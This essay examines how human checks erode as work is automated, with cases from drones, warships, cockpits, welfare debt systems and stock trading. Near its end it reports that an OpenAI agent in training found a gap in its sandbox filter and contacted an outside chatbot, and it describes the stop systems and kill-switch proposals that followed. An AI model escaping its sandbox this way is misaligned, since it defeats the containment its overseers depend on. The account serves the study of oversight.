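The operator of a small attack drone in Ukraine steers it by radio while watching its camera feed. If she sees that the target is an ambulance, she can turn the drone away until the last moment. Both sides jam these radio signals, often from close to the target, so the link tends to fail just when she would need it to abort. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

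Engineers then have to choose what the drone does when the link fails. It can turn back or crash, which wastes it, or it can continue, as many Ukrainian drones now do. The operator marks a target on her screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres with or without a signal. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At a 75% success rate, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones for each hit, compared with almost seven at 15%. A unit short of drones and under attack has a strong reason to accept the change.

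Automating the last 500 metres of a drone's flight takes away only a small chance to refuse, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds and the operator has already chosen the target. The operator loses more of that chance as the automated distance grows. Once a drone can fly the last 500 metres without its link to the operator, engineers can extend this to the last five kilometres, and then let the drone search for a target when it arrives. Each extension makes the drone harder to jam and helps hide the operator, whose radio signal can reveal her position.

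Larger weapons have similar features. Davidovic (2022) writes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target if it loses its connection in the last moments.

Jamming doesn't always force this choice, because an operator can control a drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that jammers can't affect. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones of this kind, and the operator can abort the attack until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it works for many short flights.

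People can also handle a lost link badly. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, with 176 people on board, for a cruise missile. According to Iran's account, which Bode and Watts describe, the operator tried to get permission to fire but couldn't reach his commanders. He had about ten seconds, and he fired.

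### When a human in the loop does harm

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show how difficult it is to design around human judgment. In May 1987 the captain of the US frigate *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet and decided not to engage it. The jet hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US then gave its captains more freedom to fire. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

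The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, an automated system that tracks targets and controls a ship's weapons. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. Aegis had probably contributed to the confusion by changing the airliner's track number and giving the old number to another aircraft. The captain had four minutes to decide whether to fire, and he fired. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same choice and the same radar data, but he held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter.

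Davidovic, a philosopher, argues that human control is sometimes impossible and sometimes an illusion. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a crew that waits for careful approval may lose the ship. She sees no safety case for requiring a person to approve each shot if tests show that the weapon is safer without that approval. With Aegis, commanders set rules in advance and can require human approval for some kinds of threat but not others.

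Her second, more troubling argument concerns how developers test a weapon with its operators. If operators keep rejecting correct targets, for example because something nearby looks like a school bus, developers may change the display until the operators stop doing so. Accuracy improves in the tests, and the operator remains in the loop. But the developers have removed the information that would make an operator hesitate when the object really is a school bus.

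Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets, if the information is equally good. This seems right at the moment the commander defines the class. But the information can go out of date before the weapon strikes, as it had in Minab, and a person who looks at each target has at least a chance to notice.

Ship defence remains the strongest case for letting a machine fire, because the threat is fast and usually has nobody on board. The campaigners' exception for weapons that fire at munitions depends on the same reasoning. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait thought they were firing at a munition. An exception like this protects people only to the extent that the software can tell a missile from an aircraft.

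### The rules so far

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve some new weapons, but they can waive that review when the military need is urgent. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link to the operator, it must not pick a new target, but it may continue to one the operator has already selected. The Ukrainian method of marking a target and letting the drone finish the attack would therefore probably comply.

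In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every decision a machine makes, according to DiNapoli. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 set an early September deadline for updating the directive. Around the end of that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI, according to Keating.

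Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Most countries want binding rules. When a General Assembly committee voted on a resolution about these weapons in November 2025, 156 countries supported it and five opposed it, including the US and Russia. The expert group works by consensus, so either the US or Russia could block a treaty there. The Soufan Center noted in March 2026 that the General Assembly affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, but that there is no hard mechanism to enforce them.

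Bode and Watts want a treaty to make their conditions binding at the moment of each attack. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic modes of many ship defences now in service, and the dozens of states that own such systems are unlikely to agree. A treaty that exempted these systems would be easier to sign, but it would write into law the unspoken norm that Bode and Watts object to.

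## Aircraft, benefit offices and stock exchanges

People removed human steps from passenger flights, benefit offices and stock exchanges mostly to save money, prevent mistakes or work faster. With no enemy to keep up with, they usually had time to test a change before making it, but the amount of testing they did varied enormously.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The radio operator's job ended when voice radio became clear enough for the pilots to use themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, inertial navigation, which works out a plane's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator. The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems until the early 1980s, when computers took over much of the monitoring.

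Pilots' unions fought hardest to keep the third seat. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Ronald Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly several new jets, including the Boeing 767. Flying has become much safer since then, so it is hard to argue that airlines should have kept all five people. But the two who remained also checked each other, a job that no instrument had taken over.

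The next proposal would suspend that job for hours at a time. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. They applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned a study. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on a survey, interviews and two simulator experiments with rest periods of up to two and a half hours. They found several problems:

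- A pilot who has just woken can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 525 kilometres in that time.
- One pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. The crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned.
- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated in about 90 seconds on average, and no available equipment is as accurate.
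- The lone pilot must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned cockpit systems, so their conclusion reflects a lack of proof and does not show that the idea is dangerous. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

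A second pilot can also stop a colleague who means harm. In March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit, and his co-pilot locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Having two people in the cockpit doesn't make such an act impossible, but a pilot alone for two hours has a much better opportunity to commit one.

EASA now wants manufacturers to prove the benefits of new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency has postponed its decision on flying with fewer pilots from 2027 to 2030. The delay gives manufacturers a chance to add automated checks before anyone removes the second pilot's. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, maintains that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. IFALPA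 has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but on the present evidence EASA agrees with it.

The US regulator, the FAA, put the burden of proof on those who objected when, in 1984, it began letting one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets that normally require two. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), it told worried commenters that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. It also expected the exemptions to produce useful data.

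Forty years later, the FAA found incomplete training records and falsified checks. Thirteen of 14 training providers in one category lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar Cessnas that were also flown by one pilot but certified under different rules. In September 2026 the FAA announced the end of the exemptions.

The accident figures are weaker than they look. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure what a second pilot would have prevented. It also counts aircraft instead of hours flown. Taking a permission away after four decades is much harder than asking for proof before granting it. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators' groups want the FAA to release its data, and AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*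 (2026) reports that the agency's head agreed in October to keep talking.

### How MCAS grew

Two Boeing 737 MAX flights crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Each had two pilots in the cockpit, and both crews were trying to counteract software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to lower the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that failed on Alaska Flight 261. The first version could tilt the stabiliser by just 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only if one sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow and another showed strong acceleration.

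In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. This and several other choices made sense separately, but each depended on an assumption that another choice had weakened:

| Design choice | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees | The tail has less effect at low speed | Pilots would counter a false movement within about four seconds |
| Drop the acceleration test, leaving one airflow sensor | A slow plane can near a stall without strong acceleration | Pilots would deal with a faulty sensor |
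| Act again five seconds after the pilot corrects it | The nose might still be too high | Pilots would fully undo each movement |
| Keep tilting when the pilot pulls back on the column | MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back | Pilots would use other switches to stop it |
| Leave MCAS out of the manual | Boeing presented it as acting only far outside normal flight | Pilots would hardly ever meet it |

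On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. On the MAX, this didn't work, and the manual didn't explain why. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times before the crew lost control. The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS and switches that could cut power to the stabiliser motor, but they lacked the information to use those switches in time.

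The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 Max crashes on "a series of faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", management's lack of transparency and poor FAA oversight. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing expected pilots to handle malfunctions of MCAS, an automated flight-control system they didn't know about.

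AirInsight (2020) reports the committee's finding that Boeing's own staff raised concerns about MCAS, which the company dismissed or inadequately addressed. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of the manual, because it had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The repaired MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they both show the nose too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

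### Limits the pilot cannot override

Airbus has let software overrule pilots since the A320 entered service in 1988, with a much better record. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift.

The safety case for the limits is strongest in an emergency. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the plane can safely manage. Without the limits, she would have to judge how hard to pull, and could stall the plane or damage it. Airbus's accident statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in jets with such protections than in the previous generation. But the protected group includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which warn and resist the pilot but let her push past the limits, so the figures support having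 protections but don't show that the pilot should be unable to override them.

The limits can also fail. In November 2014, two of the three airflow sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position after take-off. The computers rejected the working sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and pushed the nose down. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it by pulling back on the stick. They kept pulling until, with advice from the ground, they switched off some of the computers' data sources, which also switched off the limit.

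The three sensors gave less protection than they seemed to, because one cause disabled two of them. Still, the Lufthansa crew knew the limits existed and could find a way to turn them off. An override can be somewhere other than the control stick, provided the pilot knows where it is and can reach it in time.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare officers used to investigate when a person's benefit claims didn't match the income on her tax record. They could ask employers for payslips to find out what she had earned each fortnight, because benefits are calculated by the fortnight. From 2015 the government automated most of this work in a scheme later known as Robodebt. Officers had handled about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the new system was starting about 20,000 a week.

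The scheme often used average fortnightly pay instead of payslips. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then stops to study and claims a benefit. Averaging spreads her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she earned nothing. The system then calculates that she owes money, and she has to prove otherwise with payslips that may be years old.

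The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a case much like this one and cites 2014 figures showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53% of Australian casual workers. Averaging was therefore least reliable for the sort of work many people on benefits do.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had warned about the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal to ministers did not mention it. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism". According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000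 each. As at Cigna, automation had made it worthwhile to pursue sums too small to justify an employee's time.

Officials still noticed that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about it in early 2017. Under the old process, an officer who doubted a debt could stop working on it until she had the payslips. Taylor could complain, but most cases now proceeded without a compliance officer.

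### Michigan's two error rates

Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported. It could then send the worker a questionnaire, find her guilty of fraud if she didn't answer, and demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. Michigan Public (2015) reported more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average.

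The state later reviewed many of the findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives figures for findings the computer made alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for those in which staff were partly involved.

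| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Overturned | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Later counts put the error rates at 85% for cases the computer decided alone and 44% for cases with "some staff involvement". Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The computer could decide alone when a worker didn't reply, and many of these workers had probably never seen the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to online accounts they no longer used. Cases that reached an employee may more often have included the worker's explanation, which would make them easier to judge correctly. "Some staff involvement" could also mean that an employee did very little on the case.

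The 47.5% figure is clearer evidence that adding a person was not enough. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged the worker's quarterly wages. Much like Robodebt, the system had treated irregular pay as steady income, and the employees were judging cases that already contained the mistake. The number of accusations also mattered, because an agency that makes five times as many accusations at double the error rate accuses ten times as many innocent people.

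Michigan stopped using its computer system alone to determine unemployment fraud in August 2015. But Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found poor notice had kept people from appealing in time. The University of Michigan (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and that those in a lawsuit over the system waited nearly nine years for a US$20 million settlement.

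### Twenty minutes and forty-five minutes

Trading programs can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what they are doing. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

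High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that day other programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. Volume rose, so the fund manager's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points in 20 minutes, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. In an earlier sale, the same firm had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price, and took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. A trader selling by hand would have had many chances to stop as prices collapsed.

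The selling program was not the only cause. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing huge deceptive orders that day. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

Two years later, the broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight trading servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders set off an old function on that server. The function couldn't detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight received 212 small orders and made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. It lost over US$460 million.

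Knight's employees had the authority and good reason to stop the trading, but they didn't know where the fault was. Before the market opened, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While searching for the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which increased the losses. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk monitor was not connected to its order system, so orders didn't stop automatically when the firm exceeded its own financial limits.

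### Putting a pause back

Prices stopped falling in the flash crash after an unusually short pause in trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's system automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling for several more minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company was judging its own safeguard, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing is good evidence that the pause helped.

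Few people can reconsider a trade in five seconds, so that pause mainly gave other programs time to respond. US regulators have since adopted longer halts:

| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The fall reaches 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The fall reaches 20% | Trading stops for the day |
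| A large company's share price is stuck for 15 seconds at 5% above or below its recent average | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| A smaller company's share price is stuck in the same way at 10% | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |

The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., and the limits on individual stocks are wider for very low-priced stocks and, in many cases, near the close.

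The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% threshold, and a review by exchanges and other market firms found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt. Nobody can tell how much further prices would have fallen without the halts, because there was no comparable market that lacked them.

Trading halts worked less well in other episodes. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Dealers price a fund by looking at the shares it owns, so pauses in those shares made the funds harder to price, and some fell far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after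 the first halt, probably because investors feared being unable to sell. China suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

A halt is therefore useful if it gives people time to discover that a price is wrong, but harmful if it mainly makes them afraid of being unable to trade. It isn't a refusal point, because trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has decided that it should. Each person can use the time to decide whether to trade.

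### Who could object in time

EASA could demand proof before airlines removed a pilot, and manufacturers couldn't proceed without its consent. The FAA had similar power over MCAS, as ministers did over Robodebt, but it was of little use because they had incomplete information. FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without being properly told by Boeing that the system had become much stronger. Ministers could have demanded proof that Robodebt's averaging was lawful, but the proposal concealed the reason to ask for it.

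Visible harm helped get these systems stopped, though less reliably than one might expect. Knight lost money within minutes of its mistake, so nobody had to persuade the firm to stop. The first MAX crash was just as visible, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, the agency's own analysis estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash, in March 2019.

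The welfare systems harmed people through letters sent to separate households, while the agencies saw money coming in. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about US$3 million to more than US$69 million in a little over a year, and an official looking at that figure would have thought the system was working.

People on benefits mostly had to object one at a time, whereas pilots have unions that can take part in a regulator's decision and traders can afford lawyers. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The rulings were not public, and the department didn't appeal, which kept the question from a higher court. The department continued to average other people's income. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt, challenged the method in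 the Federal Court, represented for free by Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began.

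## What keeps a refusal point working

An organisation can act when a manager first proposes to remove an official from a process or give the official less time, without waiting for a lawsuit like Deanna Amato's. Chemical plants have done something like this for decades.

### Reviewing the whole process

In March 1974, engineers at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which no qualified mechanical engineer had checked. The pipe failed in June, and the explosion killed 28 people.

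Many plants now try to catch such decisions through "management of change". A 1992 US safety rule requires sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals to write down, before changing a process, the technical reason, the effect on safety and who has to authorise the change. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. In 2009 the regulator added that staff cuts and reorganisations can also count as changes if they affect how the plant runs.

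A safety review procedure only works if people finish the review before going ahead. BP had such a procedure at its Texas City refinery, but workers moved into trailers near a hazardous unit before the company had completed the review. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 people in and around the trailers.

A company could also review every change properly and still approve too many. The US rule partly addresses this by requiring the company to re-examine the hazards of the whole process at least every five years. An office could do the same with an inventory of its refusal points that lists who can refuse at each one, where she gets her information, how long she spends on a case, when she last refused and which other checks rely on hers.

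Suppose the country that disconnects criminals' phones had kept such an inventory and had required at least three refusal points for every request. It started with six. A reviewer might have treated the six changes like this:

| Proposed change | Refusal points left if approved as proposed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software compiles the list of numbers | 5 | Approve |
| The prosecutor approves a rule once a year | 4 | Approve, but she still sees requests for more than 100 numbers |
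| The duty officer sees a risk score instead of the file | 3 | Approve |
| The lawyer has an hour to object | 2 | Reject, and hire a night lawyer |
| The technician takes over the network manager's decision | 2 | Reject |
| Software enters the command | 2 | Let software type the numbers, but the technician must confirm them |

If each person again refuses 30% of harmful requests, 34.3% of the small ones get through instead of all of them. Only 24% of the large ones get through, because the prosecutor still sees them. The country pays for a night lawyer and keeps the network manager, but it still gets fast disconnections and fewer typing errors. The minister could try to avoid the prosecutor by splitting his 40,000 phones into 400 requests of 100, so the limit should apply to the week's total.

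Three is an arbitrary minimum, and the right number depends on how much harm a bad request can do. Nobody seems to have tested whether an inventory slows automation creep. A manager could defeat the inventory by listing the duty officer as a refusal point even if the officer only signs what the risk score recommends.

Governments have occasionally reviewed a whole nuclear system in this way. In 1990 US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to look for ways someone could launch a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that the review found an electronic back door into the radio network that carries launch orders to Trident submarines. The Navy then had to change how crews verified those orders.

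In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered another independent review of the weapons, command systems and warning systems. Most of these reviews' findings are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has fixed the problems.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new round of reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. It defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and says they should cover AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to leaders as well as in the command system. This scope matters because a review that covered only the launch order would miss most of AI's role. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US nuclear forces said in March that AI was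 "now integral" to his command's mission.

Finding qualified reviewers could be difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. Earlier reviewers could also assume that equipment would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but those assumptions may not hold for AI.

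### Designing the check

A reviewer with fewer cases can read each one. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests saving their attention for larger decisions. Similarly, OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to use Auto-Review, a feature that sends only risky operations back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is close to the arrangement that Anthropic left out of its experiment, so figures from OpenAI on how often employees stop a flagged operation would be very useful. The weakness of this approach is that nobody sees a dangerous operation that the software classifies as safe.

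The process should also stop if the reviewer does nothing. An official could then block a lawful payment by ignoring it, so after a deadline the case should go to a second official rather than be approved automatically. A defense against incoming mortar rounds can't wait for a reviewer, but few office decisions are that urgent.

A guaranteed minimum review time requires enough staff. Giving each of 400 daily cases five minutes takes more than 33 hours of review a day, or at least five people working eight-hour shifts. A manager who locks the "approve" button for five minutes without hiring anyone will get a backlog, and reviewers may spend the wait answering email. Limiting how many cases each person receives is probably better. There is some evidence that delay alone helps. Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that, taken together, reduced over-reliance on AI, and one of them made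 people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. The clearest example in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of US legislation, is a California bill about decisions such as firing and promotion. It would let an employer use an algorithm's recommendation but require a human reviewer to compile her own evidence about the worker. A Washington bill would require schools to investigate independently before disciplining a pupil flagged by software. Such rules take time to follow, and they fail if the "independent" evidence comes from the same database, just as a second look at the target list would not have saved the school in Minab.

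Even a well-informed reviewer may approve a case if refusing could cost her the job. Khan describes another California bill that would give workers at critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also barred companies from using performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Dropping that ban weakened the bill considerably, because a scorecard like Cigna's could create such pressure. A third bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

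Laws like these can't easily stop a manager from quietly giving the next promotion to someone more agreeable. Designers can help by making refusal less confrontational, since Milgram's volunteers seem to have stopped more readily when they didn't have to defy the experimenter. For example, the certifying officer could have a button that refers a voucher to another office without her giving a reason. A superior who wanted to overrule her could be required to sign the payment in his own name. Lawful payments would still go through, but he would have to decide whether to put his signature on the payment to the militia.

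### Testing whether reviewers refuse

An organisation can test whether a reviewer stops bad cases by adding known bad cases to her work. At many airports, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Undercover teams also try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015, US investigators got them past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to ABC News. The government promptly reassigned the screening agency's acting head and ordered retraining. Without the leak, passengers could have kept assuming that the checks worked, which is a good reason to publish catch rates.

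A seeded test doesn't need to be large to detect a bad failure. Suppose the treasury wants to know whether its certifying officer stops half of fraudulent vouchers or only a tenth. It puts *n* fake frauds in her queue and passes her if she stops at least *k* of them. If she stops each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of passing is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

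where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* vouchers from *n*. The test can go wrong in two ways:

| Fake frauds | Must stop at least | Officer with a 10% catch rate passes | Officer with a 50% catch rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 4 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 7 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Thirteen fake vouchers is the smallest number that keeps both risks below 5%. If she reviews 100 vouchers a day and one in 200 is fake, the test takes 26 working days. Telling a 40% catch rate from a 50% one with the same confidence would take about 270 fakes, or more than two years of her work. To detect a difference that small, the treasury would have to combine results from the whole office, and the combined results could hide one very weak reviewer.

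The fakes also affect the alertness they are meant to measure. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If one real voucher in 1,000 is fraudulent, adding one fake per 200 makes frauds, real and planted, about six times as common. The officer may become more alert as a result, which is welcome, but her score will then overstate how well she would do without the test. The score will also be too high if her manager picks easy fakes, so someone outside the office should write them.

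Fake test cases can also do harm. The treasury would need a reliable way to stop an approved fake from releasing real money. Simulated data caused the nuclear false alarm of 1979, so tests of a warning system should run on separate equipment.

Testing whether someone would refuse a wrongful order is harder but possible. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor they didn't know telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were going to give it until a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to comply. The studies were small and differed in several ways, but the results suggest that people are much more likely to refuse when they know the subject and can consult others.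 An employer who deceives staff in this way may lose their trust, and after the first test staff will suspect that any strange order is another test.

### Stopping a system from outside

Trading halts can stop a market even if no trader chooses to, and in 2026 OpenAI built a comparable system for its research. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox, an isolated environment, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

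OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that now tracks the company's research jobs. The system can end a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into her program. If Control Room itself fails, output from the most advanced models also stops, which is the safer default.

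The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September the agent had been online for about 15 minutes before anyone acknowledged the alert, so it would have stayed connected for longer than that even if someone had then immediately decided to stop it. Automatic stops can shorten the delay. When monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it now pages the security team and halts the job. People could hardly review every action in advance, because OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

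OpenAI also has release reviews that require a decision before anything happens, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* described in November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions at each stage. The Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees those decisions. The committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025.

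The power to stop a model therefore lies with OpenAI's employees, its software and its foundation's board. The people involved know the systems best, but the company loses money when they stop a model. The committee may work as a refusal point for releases if staff tell it what is wrong, though the FAA's experience with MCAS shows the risk of relying on staff to do so.

American politicians disagree about whether anyone besides the companies should control a kill switch for AI. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the companies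 in control of the switch, Stan reports, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that month asking experts to consider a shutoff, but CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* says the order doesn't yet require one. He promoted the idea again in November when he released a wide set of AI recommendations, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

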